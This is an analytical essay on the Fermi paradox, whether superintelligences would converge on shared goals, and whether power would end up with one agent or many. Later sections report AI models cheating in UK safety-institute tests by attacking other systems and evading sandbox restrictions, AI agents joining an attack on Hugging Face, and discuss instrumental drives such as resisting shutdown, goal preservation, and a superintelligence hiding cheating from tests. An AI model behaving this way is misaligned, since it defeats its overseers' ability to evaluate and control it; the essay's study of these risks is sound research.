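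Hanson gave the puzzle its best-known form. He lists nine steps from dead matter to a visible wave of colonisation: a suitable star system, a reproducing molecule such as RNA, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and the wave itself. As far as we can see, nothing among the billion trillion stars in our past universe has completed all nine. At least one step must therefore be extremely improbable, and he calls whatever prevents life from completing them the Great Filter. We may have been lucky enough to get past it already, but if it lies ahead, nearly every civilisation like ours fails to spread.

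A filter that lies ahead would be evidence of a shared fate, but the fate would have to be almost universal. Suppose N civilisations have reached our level and each independently has a chance p of spreading visibly. The chance that none of them does so is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

If a million civilisations each had a 1% chance of spreading, about 10,000 would spread, and the chance of an empty sky would be e^(−10,000), which is effectively zero. Even if each had only a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of an empty sky would be just 37%. For an empty sky to be 90% likely, each civilisation's chance of spreading would have to be about one in 10 million.

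Part of a civilisation could also be an exception. Bostrom notes that a single nation could launch a self-replicating probe, and one would be enough to start the process. A temporary setback would only delay it, as he pointed out in a 2008 article that Centauri Dreams' *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi* (2008) describes. Europe took about a thousand years to recover from the fall of Rome, which is a short time on a scale of millions of years.

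Hanson reviews several astronomers who expected civilisations either to destroy themselves or to become peaceful and lose interest in growth. He objects that such changes would have to follow "with a very high reliability", and that the astronomers give no reason to expect this. He prefers to put most of the filter in the past. There would be eleven steps in all: nine hard biological ones, finding a suitable planet, and not destroying ourselves soon. If each step cut the odds by a factor of 100, the total reduction would be 10²², enough to account for 10²¹ stars. On those figures we would have a 1% chance of surviving our own stage, which is low but far higher than the one in 10 million above.

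### Proposals for a common fate

Writers still propose fates that all civilisations might share. *The Sustainability Solution* suggests that exponential growth may be unsustainable everywhere. That could well be true, but a civilisation can stop growing exponentially and still travel. At a thousandth of the speed of light, it would cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in 100 million years, not counting stops.

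In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) proposes that intelligent species invent contraception, have too few children and die out. Selection is a serious problem for this idea, because any group that kept having large families would make up a growing share of the population. Bostrom (2009) gives the example of the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control and sees high fertility as a blessing. Dougan also has to explain why the machines left behind don't colonise the galaxy, and suggests that they never become conscious and that they stop working once their makers are gone. But a probe could copy itself without being conscious, as bacteria presumably do.

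Misaligned AI is a poor filter for a similar reason. It might kill its makers, but that would explain the empty sky only if the AI also ceased to exist or never spread into space. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues more generally that a filter can't explain the silence if it acts only after a civilisation has built self-replicating probes, because the probes can continue without the civilisation.

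The most interesting proposal for convergence is what Bostrom called the strong convergence hypothesis. He grants that it would be extraordinary if billions of societies like today's nations all declined to colonise space. But by the time a society can send out probes, it may also have superintelligent AI. If there is a sound reason not to spread indiscriminately, every superintelligence might discover it and either persuade or overrule its government. It could also build faster ships to overtake and destroy any probes that had already left.

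Unlike the other proposals, this one describes a process, as Hanson had asked. But it still needs a reason that would persuade all minds, whatever their goals, and neither Bostrom nor Clemmensen found one. Bostrom also points out that a civilisation could get more of whatever it values by expanding.

Other civilisations may have spread without our noticing. Sergey Ivliev's *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that an empty-looking sky is evidence against civilisations that harvest the energy of whole galaxies, but doesn't rule out machines that expand with little visible effect. He recommends looking for artefacts closer to Earth, for example in images of the Moon. If he is right, we can infer even less from the empty-looking sky about how civilisations end up.

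### Grabby aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, model a universe in which many civilisations expand but we still see none of them. "Loud" civilisations expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the regions they control, while "quiet" ones lack at least one of these traits. The model simplifies loud civilisations into "grabby" ones, which all expand at the same speed and stop only when they meet one another.

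The model begins with the puzzle of why humanity seems to have appeared so early. If life needs n hard steps to reach our level, the chance of completing them within a time T grows as Tⁿ. With six steps, the paper's middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable for ten times as long has a million times the chance. Many small stars will last much longer than the Sun, so most advanced life should appear far in the future.

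Grabby aliens would explain why we arose so early. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can arise in empty space as we did, so any civilisation like ours must arise before then. We don't see them because they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light. Their light would reach us only shortly before they did, and if they had already reached us, we would not exist to look for them.

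Hanson and colleagues fit the model to the evidence and estimate that loud civilisations already control 40–50% of the volume of the universe, and that we could meet them in about 200 million to 2 billion years. These estimates assume that our own date is typical of the dates when loud civilisations begin. If planets around small, long-lived stars are mostly uninhabitable, that could explain our early arrival without aliens.

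The model also helps test the idea of a shared fate. Suppose loud civilisations grow out of quiet ones, and quiet ones last a million years on average. We should then expect our galaxy to have ever had another quiet civilisation only if fewer than about 1 in 10,000 quiet civilisations turn loud, and to have one now only if fewer than about 1 in 10 million do. So either our galaxy has had no other civilisations, or nearly all civilisations end without expanding, which would be a bad sign for humanity.

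The model assumes that grabby civilisations behave alike at their frontiers but, like the wise-singleton picture, doesn't specify their goals. Each civilisation could do something different with the 100,000 to 30 million galaxies behind its frontier.

### We may simply be alone

All of this assumes that civilisations are common enough for their absence to need explaining. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that we can't assume this. The usual estimate multiplies several factors, such as the fraction of planets with life and the fraction of those that develop intelligence, using a single best guess for each, which hides how uncertain the factors are.

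"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which the chance of intelligent life at any given star is the product of nine factors. If each factor is exactly 0.1, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it is empty is around 4 in 10⁴⁴. If each factor could instead equally well be anything from 0 to 0.2, its average is still 0.1, but the galaxy turns out empty 21% of the time, because a few very small factors are enough to make intelligent life extremely rare.

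Using ranges that they think reflect current science, Sandberg and colleagues get an average of 27 million detectable civilisations per galaxy and a median of 0.32. Most of the uncertainty comes from how easily life begins. They then calculate how different kinds of negative evidence should change the odds:

| Evidence taken into account | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
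|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation found at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight, in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Individual radio searches therefore matter very little. In 2026 astronomers using China's FAST telescope examined 33 planetary systems and found one promising signal, which was probably interference from Earth, according to ECOticias' *Chinese astronomers searched 33 star systems for alien signals* (2026). Two telescope arrays recorded more than 20 million radio detections while watching the planet K2-18b. Space Daily's *The search for alien radio signals from K2-18b* (2026) reports that none came from the planet, and that this rules out only a small part of what a civilisation might do.

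Sandberg and colleagues also conclude that the silence is very weak evidence about our own future. It mostly suggests that life is rare. Taking the silence into account lowers their median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but it lowers their median estimate of a civilisation's lifetime by at most about half.

That conclusion partly depends on an assumption about convergence. The ranges used by Sandberg and colleagues allow civilisations to disappear after a century, but they also assume that at least 1% of civilisations become detectable. If every civilisation ended up in a long-lived but undetectable state, the true figure would be far below 1%. Sandberg and colleagues accept that great uncertainty about this factor could change their result.

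A rough calculation shows how much the silence could support such a fate. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to the idea that all civilisations end up undetectable. If it is true, the sky is certain to be silent. If it is false, and other civilisations would have settled the galaxy by now, the sky is silent only if we are alone, which has a 52% chance. The probability of a common silent fate then rises to

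$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.52} \approx 9\%$$

The silence nearly doubles the figure, which is the most it can do on these assumptions. If we had been almost certain that the galaxy was full of life, the same silence would have made a common fate look almost inescapable, which is why it once seemed such strong evidence. The silence also can't rule out the opposite kind of convergence, in which every civilisation expands, because there may have been no others to expand.

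Researchers also disagree about how to reason from our own existence. *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* applies the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. For example, there might be three equally likely worlds, two with the filter behind us and one with it ahead. If the third has three times as many civilisations at our stage as each of the others, the assumption raises its probability from a third to 60%. With realistic numbers of planets, the shift would be overwhelming, and under this rule we should expect almost every civilisation like ours to fail to spread.

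*Where is everybody?* (Claude, 2026), an analysis of public data by the AI model Claude, found that no other assumption mattered as much as whether all advanced civilisations end up in the same state. Its main estimate is a 73% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and nobody is on the way from another galaxy, and a 16% chance that other civilisations have arisen but none has kept spreading. Under the assumptions behind other well-known views, the 73% figure ranges from 13% to 94%.

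Even if a filter stopped every civilisation from spreading through space, that would not show that they all end up in the same state. Some might die in wars, others might live contentedly around their own stars, and others might spend billions of years under a tyrant who forbade space travel, though all of these would look the same from Earth.

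## Would different superintelligences want the same things?

Bostrom's strong convergence hypothesis requires a reason not to colonise space that would persuade every superintelligence. Whether any reason could persuade them all depends on how much they would have in common. Suppose one superintelligence wants to cure every disease and another wants to make as many paperclips as possible. They might know the same physics and be equally good engineers. Both might also want electricity, factories and freedom from interference, but they would still disagree about what the factories should make.

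Superintelligences might converge in their abilities, their intermediate aims or their final goals, and each of these is a separate claim. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an intermediate aim is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. Two superintelligences that agreed on everything except their final goals could still build completely different worlds.

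### Abilities and beliefs

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence. Developers could keep increasing computing power, data and model size. They could discover a fundamentally new kind of algorithm. Large numbers of AGIs could form groups, such as fully automated companies, that are far more capable than any single member. Or AIs could speed up AI research, producing better AIs that speed it up further. Progress will probably happen on several pathways at once, and a gain on one may help with the others.

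The pathways could lead to very different machines, such as one enormous model or millions of human-level ones that divide up the work. But all of them would fall below the same theoretical ceiling, which researchers call Universal AI. Its formal version is an imaginary agent named AIXI. AIXI begins by considering every environment that a computer could simulate, and treats simpler ones as more probable. It updates these probabilities as it observes the world, then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. The Legg-Hutter score measures how close any other agent π comes to this ideal:

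$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here μ is an environment together with its rewards, V is the agent's expected total reward there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the sum. AIXI has the highest possible score, but real computers can only approximate it. Genewein and colleagues note that two agents with similar scores below the maximum may be good at very different things. Even superintelligences might therefore have quite different abilities.

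Different superintelligences' beliefs about the world should become more alike as they gather evidence. Suppose two AIs watch a coin that is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time. One starts out 10% confident that the coin is biased, and the other 90%. After 40 heads in 50 tosses, both will be more than 99.9% sure that it is biased. But if one AI gets a reward for heads and the other for tails, they will still want the coin to land on different sides, and more tosses won't change that.

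AIXI leaves the goal open in the same way, because the rewards are part of the environment and the theory works for any rewards a computer could calculate. AIXI will try to cure patients or make paperclips, depending on which is rewarded. Theorists have also described ideal agents that don't seek an external reward, such as a knowledge-seeking agent, which chooses the actions it expects to most reduce its uncertainty about the world. Genewein and colleagues suggest that it would avoid irreversible changes and favour cooperation, since sharing knowledge does not use it up. So we could not work out what a perfectly intelligent agent would want from even a perfect theory of intelligence.

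### Useful for almost any goal

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. Even an AI that only wants to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, an example that *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) takes from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The aims Bostrom lists are survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources, and later writers add power.

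The argument moves quickly from the claim that something would be useful to an agent to the claim that the agent will try to get it. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help with most people's goals, but few people try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it improved its technology first.

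Gallow then asks what a superintelligence would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two options, it would be equally likely to prefer either. Even odds would be dangerous if one option were to eliminate humanity, but real choices usually have many more than two options. Gallow finds that random desires favour only three kinds of choice.

One tendency is to keep options open. Suppose an AI is offered five prizes on successive days, and the game ends when it takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, there is an 80% chance that it will pass up the first. Another tendency is to keep its present desires. Suppose the AI can keep its desires and then choose between A and B, or adopt new desires that will make it choose A. Two of the three possible outcomes require it to keep its desires, so if each outcome is equally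 likely to be its favourite, it will keep them two times in three. The third tendency is to leave less to chance, because a gamble's value is an average over good and bad outcomes, which makes it less likely to be the best option available.

An AI can prefer to have more choices later without wanting to survive. Gallow imagines an AI that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans start with a round of roulette, so an AI with random desires will probably play. Gallow concludes that these three tendencies at best weakly support the idea that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

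Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also uses random goals but reaches a conclusion more favourable to the instrumental convergence thesis. He shows that power, on several definitions, helps with most goals. However, we often can't say which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants, because control of a navy and control of a bank, for instance, are useful for different things. The thesis predicts more about an agent with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power, since that power would let it bring about its favourite outcome, whatever that was. If Tarsney is right, the thesis is stronger for the superintelligences that people worry about most than for ordinary AI systems.

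An agent may want power without being willing to do anything to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says he would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The case for existential risk depends on AIs pursuing power even if this permanently disempowers humanity. Thorstad argues that neither the usual informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking show that they would. This is a good objection to the claim that catastrophe follows from rationality alone. But Thorstad's restraint comes from his other values, and we can't assume that an AI would share them.

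Philosophers also dispute whether a rational agent must preserve its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, argues that it need not, because instrumental rationality only requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it. This seems to overlook that an AI that wants to make paperclips still has that goal when it decides whether to drop it, and can foresee that dropping it will mean fewer paperclips. A reply on LessWrong argues that developers will probably build AIs that want to preserve their goals anyway, since humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that are not. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that even an agent that cares about its goals may want to change them so that it always honours contracts, because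 others will then trust it.

If superintelligences tend to preserve their goals, the convergence thesis is less likely to be true. An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants to cure disease would both resist any change to their goals, so their goals would stay different. Gallow's analysis supports goal preservation more strongly than any other aim on Bostrom's list.

### Could intelligence settle the final goal?

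According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of final goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* relates the thesis to David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and can't produce them. An agent that wants only paperclips can work out how to make more of them, but reasoning can't make it want something else.

This claim is about which goals are possible, and it doesn't imply that goals will be random. Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument, but thinks it reasonable to suspect that an AI trained to do a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. If every developer trained for the same things with the same methods, their superintelligences might share final goals. The developers' choices would have caused that convergence, so a civilisation that made different choices could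 reach a different outcome.

An agent's control over its own mind may rule out some goals. In 1997, Bostrom described an AI that switches on its own pleasure instead of solving a physics problem. His argument concerns an "autopotent" agent, which has complete knowledge of itself and complete power over itself. Such an agent could even put itself into exactly the state it would have been in after solving the problem. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar failure, the delusion box, in which an agent alters its sensory inputs so that they always show the maximum reward.

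Hanson (1997), in *Superintelligences' motivation*, suggested another remedy besides giving the agent a goal in the outside world. The agent could want to do what people tell it and also want to keep wanting this. Bostrom agreed the next day and divided possible values into four kinds. An agent might value an internal state, such as pleasure; an internal state with the right history, such as pleasure from a virtuous act; an external state, such as complexity in the world; or an external state with the right history, such as complexity that evolved without human intervention. The argument is a problem only for the first kind, where an agent values pleasure however it comes about.

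Bostrom says that no stable autopotent agent could care only about its own pleasure, but such an agent may be possible. An AI that wanted its pleasure to last would have a reason to protect its hardware and electricity supply. It would be useless for physics, but it might last a very long time.

### Moral truth and competition

Some people hope that a superintelligence would discover what is right and then do it. If so, all superintelligences might come to share a goal, however their makers had trained them. This would require that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants, that a superintelligence can find them, and that finding them changes what it does.

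Philosophers disagree about whether what an agent ought to do depends on its desires or on what is actually valuable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*. If it depends on desires, an AI that wanted only paperclips would have no reason to stop making them, however much it learned. If it depends on value, the AI would be making a moral mistake. But the same entry distinguishes what an agent ought to do from what it would be coherent for it to do, so the AI could be wrong about what matters without making any error in its planning.

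Current AI systems already know a lot about morality. In an example of Russell's, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would consider doing this. It refused, explaining that the aim was to save lives and prevent suffering. This is good evidence that a capable AI would understand what people meant by such an instruction, but much weaker evidence about how it would behave. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 recognised that the attack was unethical and joined in anyway.

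A defender of moral convergence could reply that those agents did not truly understand, because anyone who fully grasps that an act is wrong has some motive to avoid it. But a superintelligence might be able to predict every moral judgement a wise person would make, and explain the reasons, without caring about any of them. It would act the same way whether or not we called that "true understanding".

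Obeying the same moral truth would not guarantee a single end-state either. If morality forbids cruelty but otherwise lets people choose how to live, two civilisations could obey it perfectly and still be very different.

Competition might lead superintelligences to share values even if reasoning doesn't. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument from work on international rivalry that states tend to survive and expand if they adopt technologies that make them richer and stronger, and tend to lose influence if they resist. This favours whatever makes a state competitive, regardless of the effect on human welfare. Similarly, AIs that value growth could come to control more resources than AIs with other values.

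But competition selects for behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose three AIs begin with equal resources and earn 10% a year. One values growth for its own sake and reinvests everything. Another wants to fill the galaxy with art, and reinvests everything so that it can make more art later. The third spends half its earnings on art every year. After a century, the first two will be equally rich, and the third will have about a hundredth of the resources of either. Competition has penalised impatience, but it hasn't favoured growth over art as a goal. A singleton would have no rivals, so it wouldn't face even this pressure.

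### Do current models grow more alike?

Researchers can check whether today's AI models become more alike as they improve, but the results would be only weak evidence about superintelligence. Today's models are far less capable than a superintelligence would be. They also learn largely from the same human writing, which could make them alike even if intelligent beings in general would not be.

The best-known study of their preferences is by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They use models' choices between pairs of outcomes to estimate how much each model values each outcome. The method, which *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) also describes, is a Thurstonian model, in which the value of an outcome varies randomly around an average. The chance of choosing x over y is

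$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where μ is an outcome's average value, σ is how much that value varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If x is worth one point more than y on average, and both values have a standard deviation of one point, the model will choose x about 76% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues then compare the models' lists of values using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. They rank the models by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. More capable models have more similar values, and the differences among models with similar scores shrink substantially as scores rise. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility convergence.

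The result is evidence that preferences and capability are linked in today's models, but it doesn't show why. Greater intelligence might push models towards the same values, or better models might absorb more of the values in their shared training data. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare equally capable AIs that had learned from very different sources. The study also measures the choices models make when answering questions, and they might act differently when they have a task to complete.

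Models may be converging on human preferences, among other things. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with people on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. A model with ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, is about 21% closer to human preferences. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Larger models also vary less in how close they come. This fits the shared-data explanation well, since people wrote most of the models' training data.

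Later training can pull models in different directions. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds that values became more compact and coherent across OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-5. It also compares three models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuning shifted the models' values in different ways, so developers might be able to counteract any convergence from the shared data.

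### Where conversations end up

Researchers can restart a conversation between AIs hundreds of times to see where it ends, which they can't do with a civilisation. In 2025 Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" attractor in the system card, or technical document, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. When two copies of Claude talked freely, they tended to drift from philosophy and gratitude towards mystical language, emoji and silence. Anthropic called this a "remarkably strong and unexpected attractor state" that it had not intentionally trained (quoted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*). *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a forum post, says that about 100% of open-ended conversations between two copies of Claude 4 end this way.

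The destination changed in later models. Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models, using various open-ended instructions. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of the results, gives the most common topic for each:

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | about 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |
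| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | about 46% |

The 35% for Opus 4 and the forum post's 100% aren't directly comparable, because one counts conversations by their main topic and the other by the state they end in. The instructions may also have differed. More importantly, if intelligence naturally led to spiritual bliss, we would expect newer and generally more capable models from the same company to keep ending up in that state, and they did not.

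Models from other companies sometimes reach the spiritual phases too. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), a Claude, a Gemini, a DeepSeek and a Qwen model all reached them within the first half of the dialogue and stayed there, while some other dialogues never reached them. A Claude model judged which phase each dialogue had reached. When the study mapped the dialogues by meaning, their endpoints clustered by model, with some overlap. This suggests that models have partly separate attractors even when their conversations look alike to a casual reader.

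*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that when prompts made models focus continuously on their own processing, models from different families described the resulting state in more similar terms than in any of the comparison conditions. But the models had all been trained on human descriptions of meditation and self-awareness, which might explain the similarity. Similar descriptions of inner life are also weak evidence of a shared final goal.

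### How often models cheat

Models' behavior on tasks may tell us more than the preferences they state. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, which it defines as any action that is outside a task's scope or that the rules explicitly prohibit. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports the share of each model's 475 runs in which an AI monitor detected cheating: 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The monitor may have missed some cases, so the true rates may be higher.

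Every model in the British tests cheated at least sometimes, which is roughly what instrumental convergence would predict, since a forbidden shortcut can help with almost any scored task. But the models used different shortcuts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Claude models mostly got around the restrictions on their own test environment. The institute concluded that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially affect cheating, which raw capability alone does not explain.

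If that remains true of much more capable systems, a superintelligence's behaviour will depend partly on who builds it and how. But cheating rates can't show what it would ultimately want. A model may avoid cheating because it values honesty or because it expects to be caught. A superintelligence that recognised every test could keep its cheating rate at 0% whatever its goals were.

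## Would power end up with one agent or many?

If superintelligences can want different things, the end-state depends partly on which of them hold power. A single dominant agent, or singleton, could shape everything to suit one set of goals. If several agents hold power, a multipolar outcome, the end-state also depends on how they fight, trade and influence one another, and it could be one that none of them wanted.

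### How one side could pull ahead

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that whoever first builds superintelligence will overpower everyone else. Supporters argue that once AIs do nearly all AI research, the developer with the best AIs will make the fastest progress, which will give it even better AIs. They conclude that a small early lead would become insurmountable.

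This requires the ratio between the leader's capability and its rival's to grow, not just the gap. If two developers have capabilities of 100 and 80 and both double, the gap grows from 20 to 40, but the leader is still only 25% ahead. The ratio grows if being ahead lets the leader improve at a faster rate. It also grows if progress speeds up for everybody while the rival stays the same length of time behind. If a rival is always three months behind, the leader has about 1.2 times the rival's capability when capability doubles every year, and eight times when it doubles every month.

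The leader could then turn its research into weapons. Amadori and colleagues list cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, defences that stop its missiles, and huge swarms of coordinated drones. With enough of these, a state could easily disarm its rivals and shut down their AI programmes. They add that an engineer who had hidden a backdoor in the AI could seize control of the winning state, so the singleton might be a few people rather than a country.

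Economic growth could have a similar effect more slowly. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. But Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same gain would take a country from 15% to about 76%, not 95%. A 76% share might still be enough for conquest, depending on the weapons each side had.

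States could also unite voluntarily. Assadi describes how national elites might gradually hand power to global institutions, or a new ideology might spread as unexpectedly as Islam did after 600 AD. Wendt (2003) argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* that people's struggle for recognition and increasingly destructive wars between states will eventually produce a world state. The long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to superpowers is in that direction. But as Assadi points out, no state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that lasted a million years before breaking up would still have ruled for only a small part of the Earth's habitable future.

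### What keeps power divided

Rivals copy each other and have a strong reason to. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), states compete to preserve their relative power because nobody else guarantees their security. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that, over two hundred years, countries adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated. Imitation may therefore limit small leads well but large ones poorly.

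A weaker side can also survive without catching up. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but Assadi observes that its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. But such deterrence depends on what technology each side has. If one nuclear power learned to block missiles and the others did not, it might be able to conquer them without being much richer.

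When three or more sides compete, the weaker ones can combine against the strongest. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), compares this to frequency-dependent selection, in which the more common a species becomes, the more other species benefit from evolving ways to counter it. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single kind has replaced the rest. Millidge distinguishes being more powerful than any single rival from being more powerful than all of them combined. An AI with 40% of the world's power could still lose to two rivals with 30% each if they joined forces.

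Distance would make central control harder once a civilisation spread into space. A ruler 1,000 light years from a colony would wait 2,000 years for the answer to an order. The colony could arm itself in that time, and if defence is easier than attack over such distances, it might stay independent for good. However, a singleton could send out copies of one AI that share the same goals and need no orders, in which case distance would divide power only if the copies' goals later diverged.

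### Two equations for a share of power

Let p be one side's share of power, with the other side holding the rest. If leads tend to grow, a simple model is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

A side with 55% gains at a rate of 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.10, or about 0.025 per unit of time, and a side with 45% loses at the same rate. The attractors are 0 and 1, where one side holds everything (a singleton), and an even split is an unstable equilibrium. This is the earlier equation for capability with its threshold at 0.5 and all rates doubled.

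A race like this looks close for a long time. Going from 51% to 99% takes about 11 units of time, and getting from 51% to 60% takes more than 4.5 of them.

Reversing the last factor makes leads shrink:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(1-2p)$$

Now the side with 55% loses share at a rate of 0.025. The two sides approach an even split from any starting share except 0% and 100%, where one side has no share to grow from. So there are two attractors when a lead tends to grow, and only one when it tends to shrink.

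If both sides always grow by the same percentage, any split between them, such as 60–40, stays the same. In this in-between case, the world tends towards neither one agent nor equality, and the result depends on where the sides started and on any later shocks.

Whether a lead grows or shrinks could also depend on its size. Suppose a lead shrinks while the larger side has less than 80% of the power, because the smaller side can still copy and deter it, but grows once the larger side passes 80%. The three attractors would then be an even split and a singleton on either side. Given the history of technology adoption, this seems more realistic than leads always shrinking or always growing, though nobody knows where the threshold would be. One large enough surprise could still turn a world that had stayed balanced for a century into a singleton.

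Both equations treat power as a single number and leave out chance, alliances and goals. If the two sides wanted the same thing, it would hardly matter which of them reached 100%.

### Does competition wear away what people value?

Assadi worries that if power stays divided, the result could be an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

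Something similar could happen to digital minds that can copy and modify themselves. If employers keep choosing the most productive copies, the population will come to consist of minds that care more about work and less about anything else. Even if these minds later stopped competing and chose their future deliberately, competition would already have changed what they wanted.

Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or defences so good that a community can ignore its rivals. As a rough calculation, if there is a 60% chance that no world government forms, a 50% chance that coordination then fails too, and a 50% chance that defence is also too weak, the chance that all three are missing is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%. These figures are invented, and Assadi doesn't argue for any particular ones. If an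 evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability is at least 15%, and it could be higher because a world government might exist and still fail to prevent it.

Modern countries keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels. This may suggest that competition is weak, but Assadi suspects the weakness is temporary, because technology now changes too quickly for selection to favor the institutions that suit it. If technology eventually stops changing, there will be enough time for selection to favor those institutions.

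Carlsmith took up the same problem in "Can Goodness Compete?", a talk at a July 2025 workshop on life after AGI. He asked whether cooperative strategies could survive against agents that maximise replication and resource consumption, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. Schaeffer's notes on the talk, in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025), separate two problems that are easy to confuse.

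One problem is competition that leaves every participant worse off, such as an arms race. All of them would prefer to spend less on weapons, so a binding agreement would solve the problem, though it may be hard to reach. The other problem arises if some values are a handicap in themselves. The "strategy-stealing assumption" is that no values are a handicap in this way, because an agent with good values can copy whatever works for its rivals. The AI in the previous section that reinvested everything to make more art later did this, and it kept pace with the AI that wanted only growth.

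But some strategies aren't worth copying. Suppose an AI that cares only about expanding burns up each galaxy it reaches to travel 1% faster to the next. An AI that wants to fill galaxies with art can't do the same without destroying the galaxies it wants to fill. If both travel at close to the speed of light, the first will reach a galaxy a billion light years away about ten million years sooner. The two are unlikely to agree to stop the waste, because the expanding AI doesn't regard it as waste. According to Schaeffer's notes on the talk, the classic answer is to prevent or constrain that kind of competition. This probably requires an authority strong enough to enforce limits on everyone, so solving this problem of divided power could mean creating something close to a singleton.

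Two other speakers at the workshop disagreed about states. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist who presented joint work with Allan Dafoe, argued that technological competition can pressure states into reducing protections for their own citizens. In Schaeffer's account of the argument, institutions affect both how well people live and how well their society competes, so competition selects among institutions. A harmless-looking technology can then make people worse off if it gives an advantage to institutions that limit their welfare. Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong.

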